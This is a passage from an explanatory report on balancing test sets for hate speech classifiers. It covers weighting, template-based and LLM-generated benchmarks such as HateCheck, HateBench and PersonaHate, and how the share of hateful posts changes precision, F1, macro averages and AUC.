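Every model had its highest ROC AUC on LGBTQ+ people or Christians and its lowest on women or Black people. Results also depended heavily on the choice of model. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest precision for all ten groups but found only 38% of the hateful posts about Muslims, and the smallest Qwen model found only 24%. By comparison, the personas made little difference to the probability the models assigned to a post being hateful.

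The scores are low in absolute terms. In a test set that is half hateful, a program that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The largest Gemma model beats that F1 for only four groups. For LGBTQ+ people, its recall is 96%, but it also flags two thirds of the harmless posts.

The test set may have inherited two problems from its source. As explained earlier, the harmless posts may not be about the group that the prompt names. Yoder and colleagues also repeated hateful posts up to twice when one of their source datasets had too few about a group, and Debevc and colleagues describe no step that removes repeats. If every hateful post in a cell appeared twice, the 666 hateful posts would include only 333 different ones, and the margin of error for a recall of 80% would be about 4 percentage points instead of 3.

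The source of some posts is also unclear. Debevc and colleagues write that they filtered the test data, but Yoder and colleagues list only 1,224 test posts for Christians, of which about 367 would be hateful at the 30% share they used throughout. Debevc and colleagues may have also drawn on the training posts. That would do little harm, because they prompted existing models rather than training a classifier on the corpus.

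### Weighting the posts instead

Cutting a corpus saves money when each prediction is expensive. Debevc and colleagues tried 300 prompt variations for each model and persona condition, which required about 19 million predictions even on their reduced test set. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries in their audit of commercial moderation services. Running an ordinary classifier on all 10,000 posts costs almost nothing, so the evaluator can keep every post and weight them.

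The weight of a post is the share its group or cell should have, divided by the share it does have:

*weight = target share / observed share*

The four categories count equally if each has a target share of 25%. Race and gender each make up 40% of the invented corpus, so their posts get a weight of 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. Posts about religion get 0.25 / 0.15 = 1.67, and posts about disability get 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. The evaluator adds up these weights instead of counting posts. For example, a hateful post about disability that the classifier misses adds 5 to the false negatives.

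Weighted posts carry less information than the same number of equally weighted ones, because a few of them have a large influence on the result. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as an effective sample size:

*effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)*

The weights in the example add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 19,792, so the effective sample size is 100,000,000 / 19,792, or about 5,050. An average over the four categories, such as average accuracy, is about as precise as one from 5,050 equally weighted posts. Drawing 500 posts from each category would have left 2,000 posts. The formula assumes that results vary by about the same amount within each category, so it is only a guide.

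Nearly two thirds of the remaining uncertainty comes from the disability group, which has only 500 posts. The effective sample size describes only the average, and recall for disability still depends on 100 hateful posts, however large their weights are. A wrong label in that group counts eight times as much as one in the race group.

The evaluator can also weight posts by cell. If each of the eight cells has a target share of one eighth, a hateful post about disability has a weight of 12.5 and a non-hateful post about gender has a weight of 0.4. The effective sample size is about 3,530, compared with the 800 posts left by equal-cell sampling. Both methods estimate the same scores, so weighting is better when the evaluator can run the classifier on the whole corpus.

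An even simpler option for recall is to calculate it separately for each group and take the plain average. This isn't quite the same as weighting the groups to 25% each, which gives religion more influence on overall recall than disability because a larger share of the religion posts are hateful.

Much of the literature on such weights is about training data, and the methods have similar formulas but different aims. *Balancing out Bias* weights each training example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its cell, so that all cells count equally. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), a survey, describes weights that only remove the link between group and class. In its example, half the people are women and 60% of all the people get a promotion. If gender and promotion were unrelated, promoted women would make up 30% of the set, but they make up only 20%, so each promoted woman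 gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

That second method would make every category in the invented corpus 27% hateful. But disability would still make up 5% of the total, so the method does not balance the groups.

*FairBalance* (2021) gives a theoretical reason for equalising the class shares. It proves that every group must have the same weighted class distribution for equalized odds to hold, a fairness criterion under which recall and the false-positive rate are the same in every group. This result applies to training data. A test set does not need matching distributions, because an evaluator can calculate each group's recall and false-positive rate whatever the shares are.

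### Balanced training data, unbalanced results

*Adaptive Prompting* balances only the training data. The researchers cut the SBIC training data to 5,000 posts to save computing time, because they needed a prediction for every post with each of 64 combinations of prompting techniques. The sample has 2,500 biased and 2,500 unbiased posts and is spread evenly over the bias categories. An exactly even split over seven categories would put about 357 biased posts in each.

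The test split was cleaned but not rebalanced, and has 1,924 biased posts and 2,767 unbiased ones, so it is 41% biased. The paper's best score on SBIC was an average F1 of 0.842 across the two classes, using Meta's Llama 3 model. This measures performance on SBIC's own mix of targets, which is reasonable for comparing prompts but can't show whether the balanced training sample helped the rare groups.

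In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) instead balanced the data by who wrote the posts. They used one classifier to guess whether each tweet in the Davidson dataset was in African American English or Standard American English, and another to guess whether its author was a man or a woman. The gender classifier was wrong roughly one time in five. They then built a training set with 3,000 tweets in each dialect, 1,750 from each gender and 8,000 others, and compared it with a random training set of the same size. Within each group, they kept the original shares of hateful, offensive and neutral tweets.

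Annotators had marked 93.2% of the African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 40.7% of the Standard American English ones. The table shows the percentage of tweets that a classifier labeled offensive after each kind of training.

| Tweets by | Random training set | Balanced training set |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Standard American English | 40.5% | 39.2% |
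| Men | 63.2% | 71.5% |
| Women | 71.2% | 71.1% |

Balancing the dialects made no real difference, since the classifier still learned that African American English is nearly always offensive. Maronikolakis and colleagues suggest that annotator bias may be the cause. The gap between men and women closed, which they count as an improvement in fairness, but this was because the classifier labeled more of the men's tweets offensive rather than fewer of the women's.

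Equal numbers of tweets per group can't correct wrong labels, including in a test set. Sampling equally from each combination of dialect and class wouldn't correct them either, because any harmless tweets that annotators wrongly marked as offensive would still be in the offensive class. It would also leave around 1,360 tweets across the two dialects and three classes, because only 2.8% of the 8,099 African American English tweets, about 227, are labeled neutral.

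Balancing a corpus by target also does not correct for imbalances in dialect. Sap and colleagues found that 78% of the posts in SBIC are in English associated with white speakers, and under 10% show signs of African American English. Unless dialect varies with the target, a sample with equal numbers of posts about each group will have a similar mix of dialects, and could provide little evidence about how a classifier treats posts by Black authors.

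### Adding posts about rare groups

The schemes so far can only rearrange posts already in the corpus. When a cell is too small, an evaluator may want to repeat its posts, as Yoder and colleagues did. If each of the 100 hateful posts about disability appeared five times, the cell would seem to hold 500. Recall would stay the same, but an evaluator who treated the posts as independent would report a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points when the true margin is about 8.

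Repeating posts before splitting the data can also inflate scores, because a copy of a training post can end up in the test set. Yoder and colleagues describe the repetition before the split but may not have carried out the steps in that order. The safe procedure is to split first and never repeat a test post.

Finding new posts is better. In the invented corpus, 400 more hateful posts and 100 more non-hateful ones would bring both disability cells up to 500. Religion also has only 500 hateful posts, so 500 would be the most each cell could contribute, and an equal-cell test set could have 4,000 posts instead of 800. Random sampling would be far too slow, so the evaluator would have to search for the hateful posts. Even if one in four of the posts found were hateful, annotators would need to label about 1,600 to get 400. The search would supply 80% of the hateful posts about disability, so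 recall for that group would depend heavily on what the evaluator searched for.

Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) measured how much a search pattern can matter in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*. They used a dataset that Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer released in 2022, made up of tweets about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women in which the group's name is the subject of a negative verb, such as "Muslims bungle everything". For comparison, they took implicitly abusive tweets from AbuseEval, which doesn't restrict sentence structure, and labelled whether each one attacked an identity group.

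Three simple classifiers were trained on tweets that fit the pattern, then tested on both those and unrestricted tweets. The last column gives the results after adding a fifth of the unrestricted tweets, about 160, to the training data and testing on the rest. F1 is averaged over the two classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Classifier | Tested within the pattern | Tested on unrestricted tweets | Unrestricted tweets, after adding some to training |
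|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 71.4 |

F1 fell by 15 to 21 points on tweets that were not restricted to the pattern. The drop was not explained by the other groups attacked in these tweets, because scores were still only 52.4 to 65.3 when Parent and colleagues looked only at attacks on groups that both datasets cover. The negative examples did not explain it either. Most were abusive tweets that did not attack an identity group, which might have made them unusually hard to classify, but two of the three classifiers did even worse when Parent and colleagues replaced them with tweets that were not abusive at all.

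Parent and colleagues conclude that the search pattern itself biased the data. That is plausible, but different annotators labelled the two datasets, so the classifiers would have learned the second team's labelling habits from the added tweets, as well as a wider range of sentences. The classifiers were also much simpler than current language models, which may depend less on sentence structure. Current models probably have the same problem, though the size of the drop may differ.

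The search pattern used to find new posts can bias a classifier's measured performance in either direction. If the classifier's training data came from the same kind of search, it will look better on the new posts than it is. If the search turns up unusual or indirect attacks, it may look worse. Comparisons between groups are least reliable when the evaluator adds posts for only one group, because a difference in recall between, for example, disability and race could then come from the search.

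Evaluators can reduce this risk by using several unrelated searches and running equivalent ones for every group. They should also search for harmless posts about each group, as well as attacks. Recording where each post came from lets them calculate recall separately for the original and added posts. Yoder and colleagues took a similar precaution when they merged datasets. They drew equal amounts of hate speech about each group from each of four sources, so that differences between datasets would not be mistaken for differences between groups.

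## Can a balanced test set be written or generated instead?

An evaluator can write texts about rare groups, or have a language model write them, instead of searching for more posts. The evaluator can then include as many texts as they want for each group without discarding existing posts. But nobody posted these texts on a platform, so a classifier's score on them partly reflects the habits of the person or model that wrote them.

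### Templates

A template is a sentence with a gap for a group's name, such as "I hate [IDENTITY]". In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used templates to build a test set that would reveal specific weaknesses in classifiers. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate, then listed 59 things a classifier should be able to do. They kept the 29 they could test with short English texts and clear labels. They excluded humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

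Each of the 29 functional tests covers one ability. Eighteen contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting."

Most of the texts come from templates that Röttger and colleagues filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They wrote another 406 texts individually. Five annotators labelled each text. When fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues dropped the text and all others from the same template, because removing only the disputed text would have left some groups with fewer texts than others. The final set has 3,728 texts, of which 68.8% are hateful.

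Even so, HateCheck is not fully balanced. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, counted 553 templates with a target group and found that 421 exist in the same form for all seven groups. Of the other 132, 81 test reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and 30 test harmless words that look like slurs, such as "queer" in the sense of "odd". These 111 only make sense for particular groups, and they are probably single sentences rather than true templates, since HateCheck has exactly 81 and 30 cases in those two tests. That would help explain why Röttger and colleagues give a lower total of 460 templates.

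The 421 shared templates give each group 325 hateful and 96 harmless sentences, so the groups are equal in size and each is 77% hateful, without discarding any posts. The sentences are identical except for the group's name, so differences in their content can't explain a gap between groups, as they could in any sample of real posts. Wang and Song used this design to show that two of four current language models miss more hateful sentences about women than about other groups. False-positive rates on the full set can't be compared in the same way, because it includes reclaimed slurs, which only some groups have.

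HateCheck's overall scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how many cases it has for each test. About 30% of the hateful cases have unusual spellings, such as "I haet [IDENTITY]", so a classifier that often misses misspelled hate speech will have low recall. The harmless cases are deliberately confusing. In the original study, Perspective correctly classified only 3.8% of negated statements such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die." Combining the results of the eleven harmless tests gives a false-positive rate of about 52%. Hartmann and colleagues measured 1.2% for the same service on ToxiGen. The version and threshold may have changed, but the choice of harmless texts probably explains most of the difference.

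Good results on HateCheck also don't guarantee good results on a platform. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers do much worse on random tweets.

### Texts from language models

Language models can produce longer and more varied texts than templates can. ToxiGen, an early example from 2022, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate about 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half toxic and half benign. Each prompt contained examples of either toxic or benign statements, and the output took the same label as the examples. People checked only a subset of the statements.

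Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, labelled every text by hand instead. They sent six language models the same requests about each of 34 groups, with half the requests asking for negative text and half for positive or neutral text. With repeats, this came to 324 requests per group and 11,016 in all. Two researchers labelled each reply, and a third settled disagreements. Removing 3,178 refusals left a dataset of 7,838 texts, called HateBenchSet, of which 46.5% were hateful.

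Equal numbers of requests did not produce equal cells (combinations of target group and label). The group totals are close, from 208 texts about Jews to 253 about Mormons, but hateful texts range from 77 for bisexual people to 153 for Christians. Sampling equally from every cell would therefore leave 77 texts per cell and discard a third of the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on HateBenchSet. The hateful shares in the table are calculated from the dataset's group counts.

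| Target category | Texts | Hateful share | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1,663 | 54.1% | 94.7% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Origin | 1,157 | 50.6% | 93.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Disability | 1,167 | 42.8% | 89.4% | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| Gender | 1,362 | 46.0% | 92.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Race | 1,578 | 43.3% | 87.7% | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| Sexuality | 911 | 38.2% | 84.4% | 73.0% | 78.3% |

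Most of the 11-point F1 gap between religion and sexuality comes from the classifier's higher error rates on texts about sexuality. It missed more of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones, compared with 6% for religion. The rest of the gap, around a quarter, comes from the share of hateful texts in the test set. If 54.1% of the texts about sexuality had been hateful, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 81%.

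The source of the texts can also change which groups seem hardest to classify. Shen and colleagues compared the generated texts in HateBenchSet with human-written comments from Measuring Hate Speech. On the generated texts, Perspective had a lower F1 for gay people than for straight people (0.667 against 0.834). On the human-written comments, it had a higher F1 for gay people (0.804 against 0.757). An evaluator who used generated texts for only one group could therefore create a gap between groups, or hide one.

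Detectors generally did better on the generated texts. TweetHate, the best of the eight, had an F1 of 0.86 on HateBenchSet and 0.74 on the comments. The choice of generator also made a large difference. Perspective's F1 was 0.88 on texts from GPT-3.5 but 0.62 on texts from GPT-4. One likely reason is that 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. One harmless text, for example, used a string of swear words to praise women's multitasking.

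### The 508 false flags

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. Their overall scores on HateBenchSet were close to the original ones, but nearly every detector seemed to fail on texts about gay people. They report that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. One of the wrongly flagged texts began "Gay people are awesome".

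The group's class counts explain very little of this. HateBenchSet has 222 texts about gay people, 84 hateful and 138 harmless. Across the whole dataset, Perspective's recall in the replication was 87%, and its precision implies a false-positive rate of about 23%. At those rates, it would flag about 73 of the hateful texts about gay people and 31 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 70%. The overall precision was 77%, so the lower share of hateful texts accounts for only about 7 points of the 62-point drop.

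The reported counts are also impossible for this group. Perspective can't have wrongly flagged 508 harmless texts if there were only 138, or correctly flagged 87 hateful ones if there were only 84. The new dataset that Becker and colleagues generated can't account for the 508 either, because it has only about 175 harmless texts about gay people. The counts may pool several groups or datasets, or be wrong.

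Becker and colleagues chose thresholds to maximise each detector's F1. They suspect these thresholds caused the problem, because it disappeared when they reran the test on the original study's results. A low threshold could cause many false flags, but never more than there are harmless texts, so the figure of 508 can't be used as evidence of how often Perspective wrongly flags texts about gay people.

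Better evidence supports the weaker claim that detectors overreact to the word "gay". Shen and colleagues replaced words in 1,000 texts with a placeholder, one at a time, and measured how much the detectors' scores changed. "Gay" was the most influential word for all three detectors they list. In the original study, Perspective's F1 on generated texts was also lowest for gay people.

### Uneven refusals and automatic labels

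For their new dataset, Becker and colleagues sent the original requests to the same six models and three newer ones. The table shows how many hateful texts and refusals each of the original six produced from 1,836 requests.

| Generator | Hateful, original | Refused, original | Hateful, replication | Refused, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 335 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 789 | 0 | 1,137 |
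| Vicuna | 703 | 693 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 339 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 319 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 703 | 742 | 24 |

Two of the newer models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, also produced no hateful texts, while Mistral-Instruct produced 1,253. Some of the changes may come from labelling, since people labelled the original texts and GPT-5-mini labelled the new ones. But the drop for the two older OpenAI models is too large for labelling to be the main reason. An evaluator who follows a published generation method a year later could get a very different test set.

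Uneven refusals also tie a text's label to the model that wrote it. In HateBenchSet, GPT-3.5 wrote 30% of the hateful texts but only 10% of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on similar data could get some labels right by recognising GPT-3.5's style. To prevent this, an evaluator would need the same mix of generators in every cell, which is impossible if one of them writes no hateful texts.

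Automatic labels add errors of their own. Becker and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's labels with the human labels in HateBenchSet and found that 86.4% matched. GPT-5-mini labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 was 0.959 for texts about Christians but 0.754 for texts about Asian people. If an evaluator relied on GPT-5-mini's labels, a classifier could seem to do badly on texts about Asian people because many of the labels were wrong.

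Labels from a model may also inflate the scores of related classifiers. On HateBenchSet, which has human labels, OpenAI's newer moderation model had a slightly lower F1 than TweetHate (0.838 against 0.844), but on the new dataset its F1 was much higher (0.891 against 0.824). Becker and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI made both the labelling model and the moderation model. The two datasets also contain different texts, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

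### PersonaHate: up to 1,000 texts per cell

Zhang and colleagues generated far more texts than they needed and balanced them afterwards. They asked eight language models for positive and negative views of the same 34 groups, and wrote the requests from the viewpoints of 2,285 imagined speakers to make the texts more varied. This produced 791,283 usable texts. Six automatic classifiers, four general language models and two moderation tools, then labelled each text. A text counted as hateful if at least four of the six labelled it hateful.

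PersonaHate contains up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 non-hateful texts per group, drawn from this pool. Only heterosexual people (854) and atheists (872) had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts, so the dataset includes all of theirs and an equal number of non-hateful ones. It has 67,452 texts in total, half of them hateful, and its largest group is only 1.17 times the size of its smallest.

Zhang and colleagues built PersonaHate as training data, but the same procedure could produce a test set. With 1,000 independent hateful texts per group, the margin of error for a recall of 80% would be about 2.5 percentage points. Generating the full pool took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on graphics processors, not counting the judges. That is far less than it would take to label millions of random tweets to find a few hundred attacks on disabled people.

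Before balancing, 13.9% of the texts were hateful, and the share ranged from 3.5% for atheists to 27.0% for Jews. These figures reflect the requests, the refusals and the judges' decisions, not how often people attack each group online.

Refusal rates again varied between models. Claude 3 Haiku gave a usable answer to 12.3% of requests, compared with 99.2% for Llama 3.1. The three commercial models wrote about 23% of the non-hateful texts in the pool but only 5% of the hateful ones. Zhang and colleagues describe balancing by group and class, not by generator, so this difference probably carries over to the final dataset.

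Three people also labelled 400 of the texts, and their majority label matched the automatic one 87% of the time. The match rate was 98.2% on the 281 texts where all three agreed, but only about 61% on the other 119. The automatic labels seem reliable for clear cases, but a test set also needs borderline cases, and those would still need careful human labelling.

People took 59.0% of the texts for human writing, compared with 77.5% of real posts from HateXplain. To see whether the data was useful for training, Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on HateBenchSet and three human-written datasets: HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and the Davidson tweets. They removed posts labelled merely offensive, which probably made the task easier.

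DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained only on PersonaHate, reached an average F1 of 77.5%, ahead of OpenAI's moderation service (73.6%) but behind the much larger Llama-3.1-70B (81.1%). Its F1 was 88.9% on the generated texts of HateBenchSet and between 70.9% and 78.8% on the human-written datasets. The next table shows how further training on PersonaHate changed the F1 of existing models, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the reported scores.

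| Model | Change on HateBenchSet | Average change on human-written datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.5 | +7.7 |

The first four models were already hate speech or toxicity detectors, and nearly all of their improvement was on generated texts. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, improved on both generated texts and real posts. So training on generated data can help with real posts, but a test set of generated texts would have greatly overstated the benefit for the four detectors.

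### A minimum for every group

*SoftHateBench* makes the sizes of its target groups less uneven than in its sources, but not equal. It uses language models to turn hateful posts from six existing datasets into arguments that sound reasonable but support the same hostile conclusion. It leaves out groups with fewer than 20 posts and keeps at most 300 texts for any group. The base set has 4,745 texts about 28 groups.

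This keeps large groups from dominating without cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. But a minimum of 20 texts per group is too low for reliable comparisons. If true recall is 80%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points with 20 texts and 4.5 with 300.

The released dataset also has no harmless texts, so evaluators can use it to measure recall but not false positives. They would need to add harmless arguments about the same groups to test whether a detector recognises hostility or just flags any political argument about immigrants. They would still be choosing the share of hateful texts, so precision measured on the test set would not carry over to a platform.

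The twelve detectors in the study caught an average of 76.8% of the original hateful posts but only 43.5% of the rewritten ones. They caught 21.2% of the most indirect version, which avoids naming the group and disguises the hostility further. Some of those misses may be reasonable. Three annotators checked 500 texts of each kind, and a majority accepted 85% of the base texts as valid examples of hate, but only 64% of the most indirect ones.

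## Why does changing the mix of posts change a classifier's score?

A classifier's score can change when the evaluator changes which posts are in the test set, even if the classifier treats every post exactly as it did before. Balancing a corpus usually changes both the group mix (how much of the test set is about each target group) and the class mix (how much of it is hateful). These two changes affect different metrics.

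### Group mix

Overall recall is an average of the groups' recalls, in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the hateful posts:

*overall recall = sum over all groups of (share of hateful posts × recall)*

The invented corpus of 10,000 posts has 2,700 hateful ones. Suppose models A and B have these recalls on it:

| Target category | Hateful posts | Share | Recall, A | Recall, B |
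|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1,200 | 44.4% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gender | 900 | 33.3% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Religion | 500 | 18.5% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Disability | 100 | 3.7% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Overall, corpus mix** | | | **0.830** | **0.810** |
| **Overall, equal groups** | | | **0.763** | **0.800** |

Model A finds 2,240 of the hateful posts and model B finds 2,186, so A scores two points higher. Model A misses half of the attacks on disabled people, but those attacks make up less than 4% of the total. If the four categories are weighted equally, B scores nearly four points higher.

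The ranking can reverse before the test set is fully balanced. If the other three categories keep their proportions relative to one another, the models tie when disability makes up about 11% of the hateful posts. Both rankings are valid, since the corpus mix shows which model catches more of the hateful posts in this corpus and the equal mix shows which does better on average across categories. But both leads are close to what chance could produce. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the margin of error is about 2 points for A's lead and 3.6 points for B's.

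The overall false-positive rate works the same way, except that each group is weighted by its share of the non-hateful posts. If the evaluator draws 500 posts per category and keeps the share of hateful posts in each category unchanged, religion makes up 31% of the hateful posts and disability 19%. B still has the higher overall recall, but the figures are now 0.808 to 0.789.

The mix of target groups affects overall recall only if a model's recall differs between groups, and current models vary a lot in how much it does. Wang and Song changed only the group's name in hateful HateCheck templates. This reversed the classification of 10.5% of the templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. Recall on the remaining templates is the same for every group, so a new group mix could change each model's overall recall on these sentences by at most that many percentage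 points.

The effect can be larger on real posts, which differ in more than the group's name. In the ten-group test by Debevc and colleagues, the largest Gemma model had a recall of 0.96 for LGBTQ+ people and 0.59 for women. Its overall recall is 0.74 when every group has the same number of hateful posts. That would fall to 0.67 if half of the hateful posts attacked women and the rest were split equally among the other nine groups, and rise to 0.84 if half attacked LGBTQ+ people instead.

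No single mix is realistic for every language and country, either. In the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled, 66% of the hate in German targeted political groups, but none of the hate in Arabic did. Religious groups were the target of 41% of the hate in India and none in Kenya.

### Class mix

Precision, unlike recall, depends on posts from both classes. Suppose a test set has *N* posts and a share *π* of them are hateful. The classifier then flags:

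- *N × π × recall* hateful posts
- *N × (1 − π) × false-positive rate* non-hateful posts

Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives precision, and *N* cancels out:

*precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)*

This is Bayes' rule applied to flags. The table shows the results for a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The three columns match an equal-cell test set, the invented corpus and the random Twitter sample. Accuracy is the share of all posts the classifier labels correctly.

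| Metric | 50% hateful | 27% hateful | 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy | 0.875 | 0.910 | 0.949 |
| Accuracy if nothing is ever flagged | 0.500 | 0.730 | 0.993 |

Out of 100,000 posts at a prevalence of 0.7%, 700 are hateful, and the classifier flags 560 of them. It also flags 4,965 (5%) of the 99,300 harmless posts, so a moderator reviewing the flagged posts would find about nine harmless ones for every hateful one. On the equal-cell test set, the same classifier flags 16 hateful posts for every harmless one.

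When 0.7% of posts are hateful, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 10% to 12%. For half of its flags to be correct at its current recall, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.56%, roughly a ninth of its current rate.

As hateful posts become rarer, accuracy rises from 0.875 to 0.949 while precision falls. Accuracy rises because the classifier is better at recognising harmless posts and the test set has more of them. But a program that never flags anything is even more accurate, at 0.993. That program has the higher accuracy whenever fewer than half of the classifier's flags are correct, which happens here when hateful posts make up less than about 5.9% of the test set. Accuracy is nonetheless common in research on imbalanced classification. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*,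 cite a review in which 201 of 517 papers used it.

### F1 can rank classifiers differently

A change in class mix can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers, even if each has the same recall for every group. Suppose one classifier has a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. The classifier in the table above flags more posts, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05.

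| Share of hateful posts | F1, freer classifier | F1, cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 27% | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 0.7% | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The ranking reverses when about 10% of posts are hateful. At 50%, the classifier that flags more freely catches enough extra hateful posts to outweigh its false flags, but at 0.7%, most of its flags are false.

In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020), Brabec, Komárek and colleagues show the same reversal and warn that researchers could pick the class mix that favours their own method. They recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting one number.

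*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), for example, compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble whose false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images are AI-generated, the single detector's precision is 0.57 and the ensemble's is 0.13. Working back from these figures, the formula gives precisions of 0.99 and 0.94 on a test set with equal numbers of AI-generated and real images, a gap that would be easy to dismiss.

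A very low false-positive rate partly protects precision when the positive class is rare. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests a spam filter with a recall of 98.66% and a false-positive rate of 0.82%, and describes its precision as resilient. The formula gives a precision of 93% when 10% of messages are spam, but only 55% when 1% are, which is nearly as rare as hate speech on Twitter. At that rate, almost half the messages the filter flagged would be legitimate.

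### Why macro-averages are not immune

Many papers report macro-averaged scores, which are the plain average of a metric calculated separately for each class. Researchers often choose them when classes are unequal in size because they give each class equal weight. This doesn't remove the effect of class mix, because each class's precision already depends on how many posts the other class has.

For the freer classifier, the macro-averages are:

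| Metric | 50% hateful | 27% hateful | 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro recall | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Macro precision | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Macro F1 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Macro F1 barely changes between test sets with 50% and 27% hateful posts, but at 0.7% it is only 0.58, the average of an F1 of 0.18 for hateful posts and 0.97 for harmless ones. That average makes the classifier look mediocre rather than terrible, even though a program that never flags anything would score 0.50.

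Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that class mix affects macro precision and macro F1 but not macro recall. With two classes, a change in class mix alone can move macro precision by almost 0.5. Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which correct for chance agreement, also depend on class mix. Macro recall, which many papers call balanced accuracy, equals the accuracy the classifier would have if both classes were the same size.

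"Macro F1" also has two definitions. The usual one averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other takes the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. When 0.7% of posts are hateful, the same classifier scores 0.58 under the first definition and 0.68 under the second. Opitz looked at 42 papers describing shared tasks (competitions in which research teams build systems for the same problem) and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. In one of these competitions, a team learned only afterwards that the organisers had used the other definition.

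### ROC AUC and average precision

As the earlier six-post example showed, average precision depends on class mix but ROC AUC doesn't. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive formulas that show where the difference comes from. In both, the threshold takes the score of each hateful post in turn, and the evaluator averages over the results:

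*ROC AUC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)*

*average precision = 1 − (share of non-hateful posts) × average of (false-positive rate / share of all posts flagged)*

The share of non-hateful posts appears only in the formula for average precision. Because that formula divides by the share of posts flagged, a false positive near the top of the ranking also lowers the score more than one further down. This weighting is reasonable for a moderator who reads only the highest-scoring posts.

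Average precision can be a problem when the share of hateful posts differs between groups. McDermott and colleagues prove that if hateful posts are rare enough in one group, and the scores for that group are accurate probabilities, the single correction that most improves average precision will almost certainly be in the other group. They simulated two groups of equal size, with positive rates of 5% and 1%. Repeatedly choosing the model with the best average precision made the ranking within the 1% group worse, while choosing by ROC AUC improved the ranking in both groups. The simulation had only 100 examples per group, so the 1% group would typically have had one positive. In four real datasets, none about hate speech, the same pattern appeared when the groups' positive rates were far apart, and results were mixed otherwise.

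McDermott and colleagues had made the groups in the real datasets equal in size, so equal group sizes don't prevent the problem. In Civil Comments, for example, comments about Black people are toxic far more often than comments about Christians. An evaluator who draws 1,000 comments about each group and picks a model by average precision could favour improvements on comments about Black people.

ROC AUC has a different weakness because it averages over every possible false-positive rate, including ones no operator would accept. At a prevalence of 0.7%, any false-positive rate above about 0.7% makes most flags wrong, even with perfect recall. More than 99% of the range that ROC AUC covers is therefore of little use to an operator who needs most flags to be right. Brabec and Machlica suggest calculating the area only over the false-positive rates that matter.

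### Adjusting precision to another prevalence

An evaluator with a balanced test set can estimate precision at another prevalence without drawing a new sample. Brabec and Machlica give a formula that rescales the counts:

*adjusted precision = (p_real / p_test) × TP / [(p_real / p_test) × TP + ((1 − p_real) / (1 − p_test)) × FP]*

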